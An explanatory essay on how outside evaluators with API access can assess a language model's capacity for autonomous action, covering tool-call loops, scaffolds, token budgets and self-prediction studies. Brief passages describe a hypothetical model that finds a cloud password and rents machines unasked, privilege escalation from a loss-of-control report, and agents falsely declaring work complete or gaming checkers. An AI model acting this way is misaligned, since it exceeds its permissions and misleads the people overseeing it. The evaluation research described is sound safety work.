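# What API access reveals about a language model's capacity for autonomous action

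## What an API call does and what counts as autonomous action

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. An API, or application programming interface, lets other software use the model. A program sends text over the internet, the model runs on its owner's computers, and text comes back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their models through APIs. Anyone with an account and an API key (in effect a password for programs) can send a model questions and tasks, but cannot examine its inner workings.

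Developers and governments want to know whether language models could act autonomously, for example by running servers, obtaining accounts or carrying out a long job without help. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists "capabilities to operate autonomously" among the possible sources of large-scale risk from general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators, who do some of the testing, often can only send inputs and read outputs. How much they can learn about autonomous action this way depends on what an API call does and what people mean by "can act autonomously".

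### One call, from request to reply

The smallest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, is a request that names a model, caps the reply at 1,024 tokens, and includes a list of messages with one entry from the user, "Hello, Claude". Most real applications add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer writes and the model receives before the conversation. The provider's software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, each depending on everything before it, until it produces an end-of-turn marker or reaches the cap.

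In Anthropic's example, the model replies "Hello!". The response also includes the token counts, 12 in and 6 out, and a stop reason, which here shows that the model finished its turn. Other stop reasons show that the reply reached the length limit or that the model declined the request. The call then ends, and the model does not keep processing the exchange while waiting for the next message.

Every call has a size limit, the context window. OpenAI defines it as the maximum number of tokens a single request can use, including the input, the visible output and any "reasoning tokens", which some models generate to work out a response before giving it. Its example is a version of GPT-4o, now an old model, with a window of 128,000 tokens, of which at most 16,384 can be output. Reasoning can easily use more tokens than the answer. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a recent Claude model answers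 a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant" with one letter, and the call is billed for 32 output tokens.

### Where the memory sits

A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because each new request includes the earlier messages. In Anthropic's second example, the user asks for a description of language models, and the request contains the earlier greeting, the reply to it and the new question. It has 30 input tokens, compared with 12 in the first request. The model receives the whole transcript and continues it. Anthropic and OpenAI both call such requests stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing after it replies. The caller must therefore resend anything the model should take into account.

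The transcript can be false, since Anthropic tells developers that they can write the model's earlier turns themselves. A developer could send a history in which the model has spent the morning repairing a database, and the model would continue from there, with no record of its own to check it against. However, Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject requests that end with a partly written reply for the model to complete.

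Providers have recently begun to store conversation history themselves, a shift that VentureBeat traces to OpenAI's Responses API of March 2025. It lets a developer send only the new message and an identifier for the previous response. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, but keeps "conversation" objects without that limit. Google's newer Interactions API stores the history for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier, unless the developer opts out. Anthropic has a trial version of this feature, in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

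Storing earlier turns on the server doesn't give the models a memory, at least not in any sense that changes the model. The same transcript is fed in again, but from the server's storage. OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens in a chain as input every time, and a post on OpenAI's developer forum, apparently quoting the company's technical reference, says that the server puts the stored items in front of the new ones. With Google's version, the developer still has to send the system prompt and the list of tools with each call.

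An API call doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. A company may train a later model on its customers' data (OpenAI says it does so only with explicit consent), but that is a separate process.

A model that forgets everything after each reply can still be used for a week's work, because a program can easily save the transcript, notes or files and supply them with every call for as long as somebody pays. Google offers to run long tasks in the background, so that the first call returns at once and the developer collects the result later. Anthropic sells Claude Managed Agents, ready-made software that runs around the model, for long-running jobs. Persistence is a property of the model, software and storage together. An evaluator who reports that "the model" kept a job going for a day, or lost track of it after an hour, therefore has to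 specify the software and storage used with it.

### From text to action

A model's text can't restart a computer by itself. Other software has to carry out the action, usually through a tool call. The developer's request describes the available tools, such as one that runs a command on a server. The model can then reply with structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs, and the developer's program either runs the command or rejects it. When this process repeats with the results fed back to the model, the model and its surrounding software together form an agent.

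Acting on infrastructure means things like these:

- running commands on a server, to read an error log or restart a program;
- renting a machine from a cloud company, which has an API of its own for the purpose;
- deploying software, that is, installing a new version where its users will reach it;
- managing credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems.

A system administrator can do nearly all of their daily work through text, so a model that produces only text can do it too. Handling credentials is more worrying than the rest of this work, such as restarting a server, because a new credential may make further actions possible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise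 its own privileges.

The word "autonomous" adds that no human picks the steps. The EU code includes "capabilities to operate autonomously" in its list of model capabilities, "degree of model autonomy" in a list of affordances and other circumstances of use, as an example of how much human oversight there is, and "power-seeking" in a list of propensities. There is good reason to list these separately, because "it can act autonomously" may mean that the model could do so if somebody equipped it, that somebody has equipped it, or that it would do so without being asked.

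### A web server that has stopped working

Suppose a small company's website goes down. Old log files have filled the disk and stopped the web server, the program that sends pages to visitors' browsers.

An evaluator builds a copy of the broken machine, gives a model a tool for running commands on it, and asks the model to get the site working. In a successful run, the model lists the running programs, finds the web server missing, reads its error log, discovers the full disk, clears out the old logs, restarts the server and loads a page to check. If the model succeeds in nearly all of twenty attempts, the evaluator has good evidence of a *capability*: the model could do this job if equipped for it. Stix and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with enough resources and with testers who get the best out of it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability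 Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because it is far from obvious what trying means for a language model, or how a tester would detect that a model wasn't trying.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use a distinction from the philosophy of ability between generic and specific claims. "Jian can hit a homerun" is generic, and "Jian can hit a homerun on the next pitch" is specific. A batter who has left the bat at home can still hit home runs in the generic sense. Claims about what a model could do if equipped are also generic, so they can be true even if the model fails on many particular occasions.

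The same model, with the same weights, could also run behind the help chat of a web-hosting company. There it can only tell the customer which commands to type, because nobody has connected it to the customer's machine. It lacks an *affordance*, a means of acting that a particular deployment gives the model. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. For example, a system may be able to open and read a social media site but have no permission to post. Similarly, the hosting company could let the model restart web servers but not buy a bigger disk. The question "can it fix the server?" may therefore be correctly answered yes for one deployment of a model and no for another. In a test, the evaluator builds the affordances, so they are no evidence of what a bank or a hosting company has connected to its own deployment.

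In the last version, nobody mentions the fault. The model has command access because the company asked it to correct a phone number on the contact page, and while doing this it finds the dead web server. It might just report the problem, restart the server, or find the company's cloud password in a configuration file and rent a second machine. It has the same abilities and means in each case, so the outcomes differ by *propensity*, how often a system does something when it is free to do otherwise. Restarting the server and renting the machine are both self-directed action, which is action towards an aim, or by a means, that nobody requested. If the company had asked the model to fix the server and it borrowed an administrator's password to do so, that would also be self-directed action, because nobody requested that means.

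Propensities also need a different kind of measurement. In the standard statistical model of ability, the chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), where θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty, so more ability always improves the chance of success. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, and a system does well on the item when its propensity falls between them. In the dead server example, a model that seeks approval before reading a log is too cautious to be much help overnight, but one that rents machines without approval is worse.

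The evidence that propensity is distinct from capability is decent but indirect. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tests four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's competence. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance. This supports measuring propensity separately, but none of the four is a tendency to act unasked, so the result leaves open how any particular agent would behave. The procedure in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* uses system prompts to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3. If a system prompt can shift a model's tendencies this way, whether the model would act unasked has no single answer, because it depends on a prompt that a company wrote and outsiders may never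 see.

In an earlier framework, Apollo Research arranges these factors in a causal chain, in which capabilities, propensities and the available affordances together lead to behaviour. An evaluator observes only the behaviour. If the model restarts the web server without being asked, it had the ability, the means and the inclination, but if the server stays down, any one of these may have been missing, and the evaluator can't tell which from the behaviour alone. Evaluators already divide their work with this in mind. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, describes some evaluations that assess what systems are capable of and others that look for problematic behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make such results informative beyond the settings tested.

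### What an API key gives an outsider

Charnock and colleagues sort an evaluator's access to a model into levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but can't see its inner workings. Grey-box access adds a limited view of those workings, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, or the chance to fine-tune the model (train it further on data the evaluator chooses). White-box access gives access to everything, including the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) and the gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the result). The levels overlap a little. Charnock and colleagues mention fine-tuning under white-box access in their text but put its ordinary form under grey-box access in their table, and some companies sell it to customers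 through an API.

A plain API key gives black-box access to the commercial product, with whatever filters and refusals the company has built in. Charnock and colleagues rank this below their own black-box level, which begins with access before release. Someone with a key can still build the server, break it, write the system prompt, provide or withhold tools, and repeat the test a hundred times. Which of these claims can that person support or refute: that the model could act on infrastructure if equipped, that it is so equipped in some actual deployment, or that it would act unasked?

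## What questions and answers can show

The simplest test needs no server and no tools. An evaluator with an API key can describe the website that has gone down and ask the model whether it could fix the site, how it would do so, or which command it would run next. Of the three answers, a confident "yes, I could" is the weakest evidence, although it seems to address the evaluator's question most directly.

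### Asking whether it could do the task

Researchers can measure how well a model predicts its own success by asking for its probability of success on each of many tasks and then having it attempt them. Overconfidence is the average prediction minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a task the model solved had received a higher estimate than a task it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. An evaluator could correct estimates that were always 30 points too high by subtracting 30, but identical estimates for every task would not show which tasks the model is more likely to solve.

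In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones, except within the Claude family.

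To test whether the percentages were related to what the models would do, Barkan and colleagues offered the models nine contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for correct code and costing a dollar for a failure. They picked the tasks so that a model could do half of them on average. The models' decisions to accept or decline closely followed their stated estimates, but those estimates stayed too high even with a record of failures in the transcript. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

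In a study by Barkan and colleagues, working on a task did not reliably improve a model's estimate of whether it would succeed, though the researchers had expected it to. They gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, allowed up to 70 tool calls per task, and asked for a new estimate after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submitting the work than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

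In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with later models on 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work (after reading the code without running it), during the work, and when reviewing the finished change.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted three-quarters through | Predicted afterwards |
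|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work by about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, so the drop is weak evidence of growing realism. Discrimination before the work was between 0.53 and 0.64, with wide margins of error because the sample was small. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence, but its confidence was still 20 to 40 points too high.

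*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) is the closest of these studies to the dead web server case. It used tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. The models estimated their success rates from the task description alone, as they would in a chat. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Both models gave themselves an 88% chance on a task involving a web connection with login tokens, so an evaluator who only asked could not have told which was better at it. GLM-5.2 then solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

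The wording of the question also matters. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), models changed their answer in over 45% of cases when asked whether they could do a slightly altered version of a task. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that models' estimates of how much effort a task would take predict success better than their stated confidence, particularly on hard tasks, so evaluators who must rely on self-reports should probably ask about effort. Developers can also train models to make better estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) raised a small model's discrimination from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. In two of them, however, a formula that used only the step number and output length did as well or better.

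Asking a model what it *would* do is even less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure and of breaking company policy. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. When the models were given a general description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they were shown the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. So a model's answer that it would never rent a second machine without approval mostly reflects its general picture of AI assistants,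 with a slight bias in its own favour.

### Asking for a plan

A good plan shows that the model knows how such faults arise and what an administrator can do about them. For the dead web server, it might list the same steps as the successful run, including deleting old logs and then restarting the program. Many tutorials contain much the same list, so a model can produce it without being able to handle this particular machine. On Linux, for example, deleting a log file frees no space while another program has the file open. An administrator would discover this on finding the disk still full after the deletion, but the next step in the written plan is to restart the server.

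In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution without planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Reasoning before answering helps a great deal with this kind of clerical work. When asked for many additions in a single reply, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, while large models that answered without reasoning couldn't get beyond six.

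Models also sometimes work out the right action and then take another. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and calculated which was best before each choice. Its written reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but its choices often didn't follow it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in simple grid worlds, where models sometimes seem to have all the relevant information but fail to turn it into the right action.

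Plans can still be useful. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, trained a small model on single web actions, such as setting a filter. Its success on isolated actions rose from 55% to 80%, but its success on whole tasks stayed at 39%. When they added an untrained copy of the model to break each task into steps, whole-task success reached 58%. The planner provided something that training on single actions hadn't, but the trained model still had to carry out the steps. An evaluator who asks for a plan in a chat doesn't see whether the model can carry it out.

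### Asking for the next step

An agent's work consists of many small decisions, so an evaluator can describe a situation and ask for one command. There is some evidence that the answers predict how well a model completes short tasks. *OpenCUA* (2025) presents a test built from 100 recorded computer tasks, which compares the model's choice at each step with a list of acceptable actions. Models that scored higher also completed more live tasks when they had up to 15 steps.

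Scoring a model against recordings can make it look less capable than it is. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent that succeeded on 12% of tasks when its steps had to match a recording and 36% when it worked live, where other routes to the goal also counted.

The more serious problem is that a question in a chat can overstate the model's capacity, because whoever writes the question has already done part of the work. For example, "The disk is full and the web server has stopped" gives the model the diagnosis. In a real run, the model has to think of checking the disk. It also has to deal with problems caused by its own mistakes, and few people would think to write a question about a server after the model has deleted the wrong configuration file.

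Next-step questions can test how a model responds to earlier mistakes, because an API caller can write the model's earlier turns. In an adding task, Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the history and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models, including very large ones, made more new errors when the history contained more errors, but Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were unaffected. Evaluators should therefore include some histories that contain errors, since a model may look more reliable than it is when tested only on clean ones.

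### From one good step to a hundred

Suppose a model picks the right command 98% of the time and a job takes 100 commands. If each step independently has the same chance of success *p*, and any error ruins the job, the chance of completing *n* steps is pⁿ. Here that is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Sinha and colleagues also solve for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s*, which is ln(s)/ln(p). At 98% per step, the model has an even chance of completing about 34 steps.

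Many errors don't ruin the job, however. A mistyped command usually produces an error message, and the model can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that it repairs nine in ten of its errors. Its effective success rate per step is then 1 − 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.998, and its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. If it repairs only half of its errors, that chance is about 37%. A model that gets 98% of steps right on the first try could therefore be a poor agent or a rather good one. A single answer can't show which, because the model gets no feedback from the machine that it could use to correct its errors.

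Models seem to differ widely in how well they notice errors. On one task, Suvarna and colleagues had models judge 32 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, only one of which had worked. Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked out the one that worked.

A test of 100 questions is also too small to predict success on long tasks precisely. If a model answers 98 of 100 next-step questions correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 93% to 99.8%. If errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake could then be anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 78%. This range doesn't account for the model's ability to correct its mistakes.

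How good is the assumption of independence? In one setting it does quite well. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested ten small agents on web tasks, and found that average success on tasks with *n* parts was within 3.8 points of pⁿ at every length, with *p* at 62%. Elsewhere it fails, in several ways:

- **Accuracy can fall during a run.** *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average step accuracy on long tasks dropped from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after an error.
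- **Long tasks can go wrong from the start.** In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first part in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. With independent steps, the length of the job shouldn't affect its first part.
- **Steps differ in difficulty.** *LEAD* (2026) points out that one step a model consistently gets wrong makes success practically impossible, even if the model tries that step many times and takes a majority vote.

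A model's average score on questions about single steps doesn't establish how often it would finish a whole task. On a task with 100 steps, an average of 98% could mean that the model always gets the same two steps wrong, so it never finishes. It could also mean that 98% of runs are flawless and the rest go wrong from the first command, so the model nearly always finishes.

Long tasks can be either harder or easier than the formula pⁿ implies. In *Beyond pass@1*, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which would imply 33% on tasks four times as long, but it achieved only 22.2%. Average success across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the 34% given by the same rough calculation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also describes real results both above and below what the formula predicts. The formula gives good reason to distrust a high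 score on single steps, but it doesn't forecast an agent's performance well.

### When a model says it can't

If an evaluator asks a model in a plain chat to restart a server, the model may reply that it has no access to any server. This may only mean that it lacks an affordance, as in the hosting company's help chat. It might do the job well once it has a tool for running commands.

A model's account of its limits can be wrong in other ways. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) analyses one long conversation in which a model seemed to present things its provider's rules prohibited as things it was unable to do. This is a single case, but it is a reason not to take "I can't" literally when the model may be refusing. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), models had to write a question they would get wrong, along with the correct answer.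 Nearly all wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

Underestimates seem to be rarer than overestimates when the question is about an agent with tools. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of predictions about failed tasks gave a chance of success of 70% or more, while only 11% of predictions about successful tasks gave a chance below 30%. None of these studies measures how often a model denies an ability in a chat and then shows it once it has tools. An evaluator can avoid the most obvious misunderstanding by naming the tools or access in the question, with wording such as "Suppose you could run commands on this machine as an administrator."

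### What the answers do establish

A model's answers to questions are good evidence of what it knows. If it can explain why a full disk stops a web server, and can do so again when the evaluator changes the details, it has the knowledge that this part of the job requires. The evaluator can also check the commands the model writes against the documentation to see whether the options exist and are in the right order.

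The format of tool calls is just as easy to check, and an agent needs to get it right to use tools. The evaluator describes a command-running tool in the request, without connecting it to a machine, and checks whether the model replies with a valid call that has the right tool name and all the required inputs. A few hundred such requests give a decent estimate of the error rate. They don't show whether the commands would have worked as intended, since a correctly formatted call can still delete the wrong directory.

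Wrong answers should count for less than right ones, because a model that misremembers a command's options in a chat could look them up in the manual once it has a terminal, as human administrators often do.

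## Turning API calls into an agent

To test whether a model can correct its mistakes, an evaluator has to let it make mistakes. The evaluator needs a copy of the broken web server and a program that passes text between the model and the machine running that copy. The copy runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can't touch real systems. Researchers call the program a scaffold or a harness. Some scaffolds are a hundred lines long, and others are large commercial products. Swapping one for another can change the same model's score by tens of percentage points.

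### The loop

At its core, a scaffold repeats one cycle:

```
transcript = [instructions, task]
while tokens used < budget:
    reply = call_model(transcript, tool list)
    add reply to transcript
    if reply has no tool call:
        stop                  # the model treats the job as finished
    result = run_in_sandbox(tool call)
    add result to transcript
```

Because the calls are stateless, an agent's work on a job is a series of separate calls, each with a longer input than the last. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes a scaffold for software repair that does little more than this. Its core loop takes about 100 lines of code, and its only tool runs commands in a terminal. It extracts the commands from the model's ordinary text instead of using the provider's tool-call format.

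Resending the transcript uses up tokens quickly. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 100,000 tokens, and all hundred calls together send about five million. Budgets that count both input and output therefore run to millions of tokens, even when the final transcript is no longer than a book.

A run on the dead web server might go like this:

1. The model requests the web server's status. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, which is that the server stopped overnight with the error "No space left on device".
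2. The model checks the disk, which is 100% full.
3. It searches for the largest files, finds a 40-gigabyte log and deletes it. The command produces no error.
4. It checks the disk again, and the disk is still full.
5. It lists deleted files that some program still has open, finds that a logging program is holding the old log, and restarts that program. The disk is now 30% full.
6. It starts the web server and loads the home page, which appears normally. Its next reply is a short report with no tool call, so the loop ends.

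### What the transcript adds

In this run, the model checked its work, found that the deletion hadn't helped and worked out why, none of which a written plan could have shown.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured how often five models recovered from failed tool calls on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. A run counted as a recovery if at least one tool call failed but the final answer was right. On the harder tasks, the average recovery rate was 38% with a plain loop, 51% when the model wrote a full plan before starting, and 57% when a planner, an actor and a reviewer shared the work. Recovery therefore seems to depend partly on the scaffold, not only on the model.

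A run also shows how long a model keeps trying. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes runs in which the model wasted resources and seemed to lose interest in improving its result. An evaluator who saw only the final score could easily mistake this for a lack of skill.

Models can stop too early or too late. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of advice from Anthropic's engineers, describes agents that mark software features as complete without testing them end to end. When a job takes several sessions, an agent in a later session may also see that some work has been done and declare the whole project finished. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that models answering medical questions sometimes reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one.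 For the web server, the evaluator can check whether the model loaded a page before reporting success and whether it then stopped making changes to the machine.

### Tools and memory

For work on a server, a terminal may be the only tool the model needs. *mini-swe-agent* provides just that, and its developers report that it scores more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. They describe it as 100 times simpler than SWE-agent, the scaffold they released in 2024. More specialised tools make sense for tasks that are awkward in a terminal, like clicking through a cloud company's website. If the tools don't suit the job, the transcript fills up with workarounds, such as a model writing its own web browser in Python to read one page.

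When the transcript outgrows the context window, the simplest scaffolds drop the oldest turns, and the model loses the information in them. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested how this affects performance. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap reasoning model, saw a fact early in an episode and later had to choose it from ten options, after the scaffold had dropped the turn that contained it. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and was right in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't, it was right in 15 of 200, about as often as by guessing. Dropping turns also cost about three to four times as much as keeping everything, although it used fewer tokens, because the provider gives a large discount on input that repeats the start of an earlier request.

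A model can recover most lost facts about a server, for example by rereading the error log. It can't recover a password that a program displays only once, and repeating a long diagnosis may take a lot of work. Models also respond differently to a lost fact. In the same test, GPT-6 Luna nearly always guessed, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose any of the ten options. An evaluator might attribute the guesses to carelessness and the missing answers to a refusal, when the scaffold caused both.

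Notes let the model decide what to keep, and notes in a file survive the end of a session. But the model has to recognise in advance what it will need. When Lencevicius told the model to repeat in each reply anything worth carrying forward, success rose only from 7.5% to 28.5%. The notes contained the needed fact in about a fifth of the episodes, and in those the model always used it. When a run fails, an evaluator can search the notes for the missing fact.

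Another option is compaction, which replaces old turns with a summary that the model writes. Anthropic recommends it for long-running agents, along with memory files and the removal of old tool results. A summary usually preserves the main course of the task, but it may omit a detail that seemed unimportant at the time. In an exploratory part of Lencevicius's test, a scaffold with summaries and notes succeeded in 92% of episodes where the model had worked the fact out from clues, but in only 43% where it had just seen it. After a bad summary, a model may repeat a fix that has already failed. Compaction can also fail to produce any summary. In three of Lencevicius's later runs on puzzle games, the model used its whole token allowance for the summary on reasoning and returned an empty one four times in a row, which ended the run.

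### Budgets, retries and several agents

A small token budget is cheap and makes models easy to compare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has capped many of its cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, but uses them to keep results measurable and comparable.

Testing with a low token budget can greatly understate what an agent can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, the average run cost only about $10. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' 80% time horizon on these cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. This horizon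 is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes with an 80% success rate. Long tasks need more tokens, so agents fail them first when the cap is low.

The gains are smaller on other benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Evaluators typically allow at most 16 million, but scores rose by only 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, whose terminal tasks resemble the web server job, going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points, and all six models were still improving at the cap.

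If the budget is too small, the transcript ends while the model is still doing useful work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to write a missing piece of a software project. The model scored 66.6 when it was given the surrounding code directly, without a scaffold. In a scaffold where it had to find the code itself, it scored 39.6 with a limit of ten steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75. An evaluator who saw only the ten-step result might have concluded that the model couldn't write the code.

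A budget can also be wastefully large, and the agent then spends the last part of the transcript repeating itself without making progress. AISI and the security company Irregular divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls as a larger budget lets more runs succeed, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway.

Retries are worth having because some failures, such as a dropped connection, have nothing to do with the model. Letting the model revise a wrong answer is more debatable. McFadyen and colleagues allowed repeated submissions, which added between 6 and 17 points on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. The web server job provides such feedback because the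 page either loads or fails to load, but many jobs provide none. If the transcript shows a model submitting one variant after another until the checker accepts one, the score probably overstates how well the model would do in ordinary use.

A good retry rule works better than forcing an agent to continue. In the LessWrong experiments, a scaffold that refused early submissions got agents to use nearly all the data labels they were allowed, but they often used them in large batches just to finish. Compaction and handing the job to a fresh context worked better.

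Several agents can split a job so that each has a shorter context, and one agent can check another's work. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start helper agents improved its results on BrowseComp, a web research test, by 2.8%. The benefit depends on the model. In Starace's experiment, the planner, actor and reviewer together beat the plain loop by 19 to 28 points for three Claude models on the harder tasks (after he excluded runs with a technical fault). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained too little to rule out chance. Several agents on a single server can interfere with each other. One might restart the web server while another is editing its configuration, and the transcript would show them undoing each other's changes.

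### Leaving work to the provider

Providers offer to handle some of this work, including web search, stored history and compaction. Using these hosted features means less programming for the evaluator, and they may match how the provider trained the model. For example, OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action, and the company trains them with that reasoning kept in the history. Outsiders never receive this reasoning as readable text, so only OpenAI's system can feed it back to the model in full.

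The drawback of hosted tools is that the evaluator can't inspect or repair what happens on the provider's side. During Starace's tests, Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that the company's own published software couldn't read, and the affected requests failed. Most of these failures occurred with the more elaborate scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks was 14 points when Starace counted the failures as wrong answers, and 28 points when they were excluded. Evaluators should check the log for requests that failed before the model could respond, and report them separately.

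### The same model with different scaffolds

Researchers knew early on that they could improve a finished model from outside. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published results on techniques such as tool use, prompting and scaffolding, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. For most techniques, the answer was more than a fivefold increase, and for some, more than twentyfold. These multiples are rough because the paper ran no experiments of its own and the techniques helped with different tasks.

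More recent comparisons hold the model fixed. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the SWE-bench leaderboard and finds a median range of 15.6 points between scaffolds for the same model, compared with 12.0 points between models in the same scaffold. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points. Teams chose what to submit, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Starace's study is closer to one. Claude Opus 4.7's scores on its harder tasks ranged from 56% to 84% across scaffolds, but his plain loop had a different web tool and no text editor, which may account for part of the difference.

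A model can also get similar average scores with two scaffolds while succeeding on different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds on tasks that involve reproducing published research, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. An evaluator using only one of the scaffolds would have concluded that the model couldn't do some tasks that it completed with the other.

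The scaffold can change which model scores higher, depending on the test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that new scaffolds shift scores but mostly preserve the order of models, and argues that a scaffold rarely lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the agreement between scaffolds at 0.85 on one benchmark, where 1 would be perfect, but at only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark (with a very wide margin of error). Models of similar strength are probably the most likely to swap ranks.

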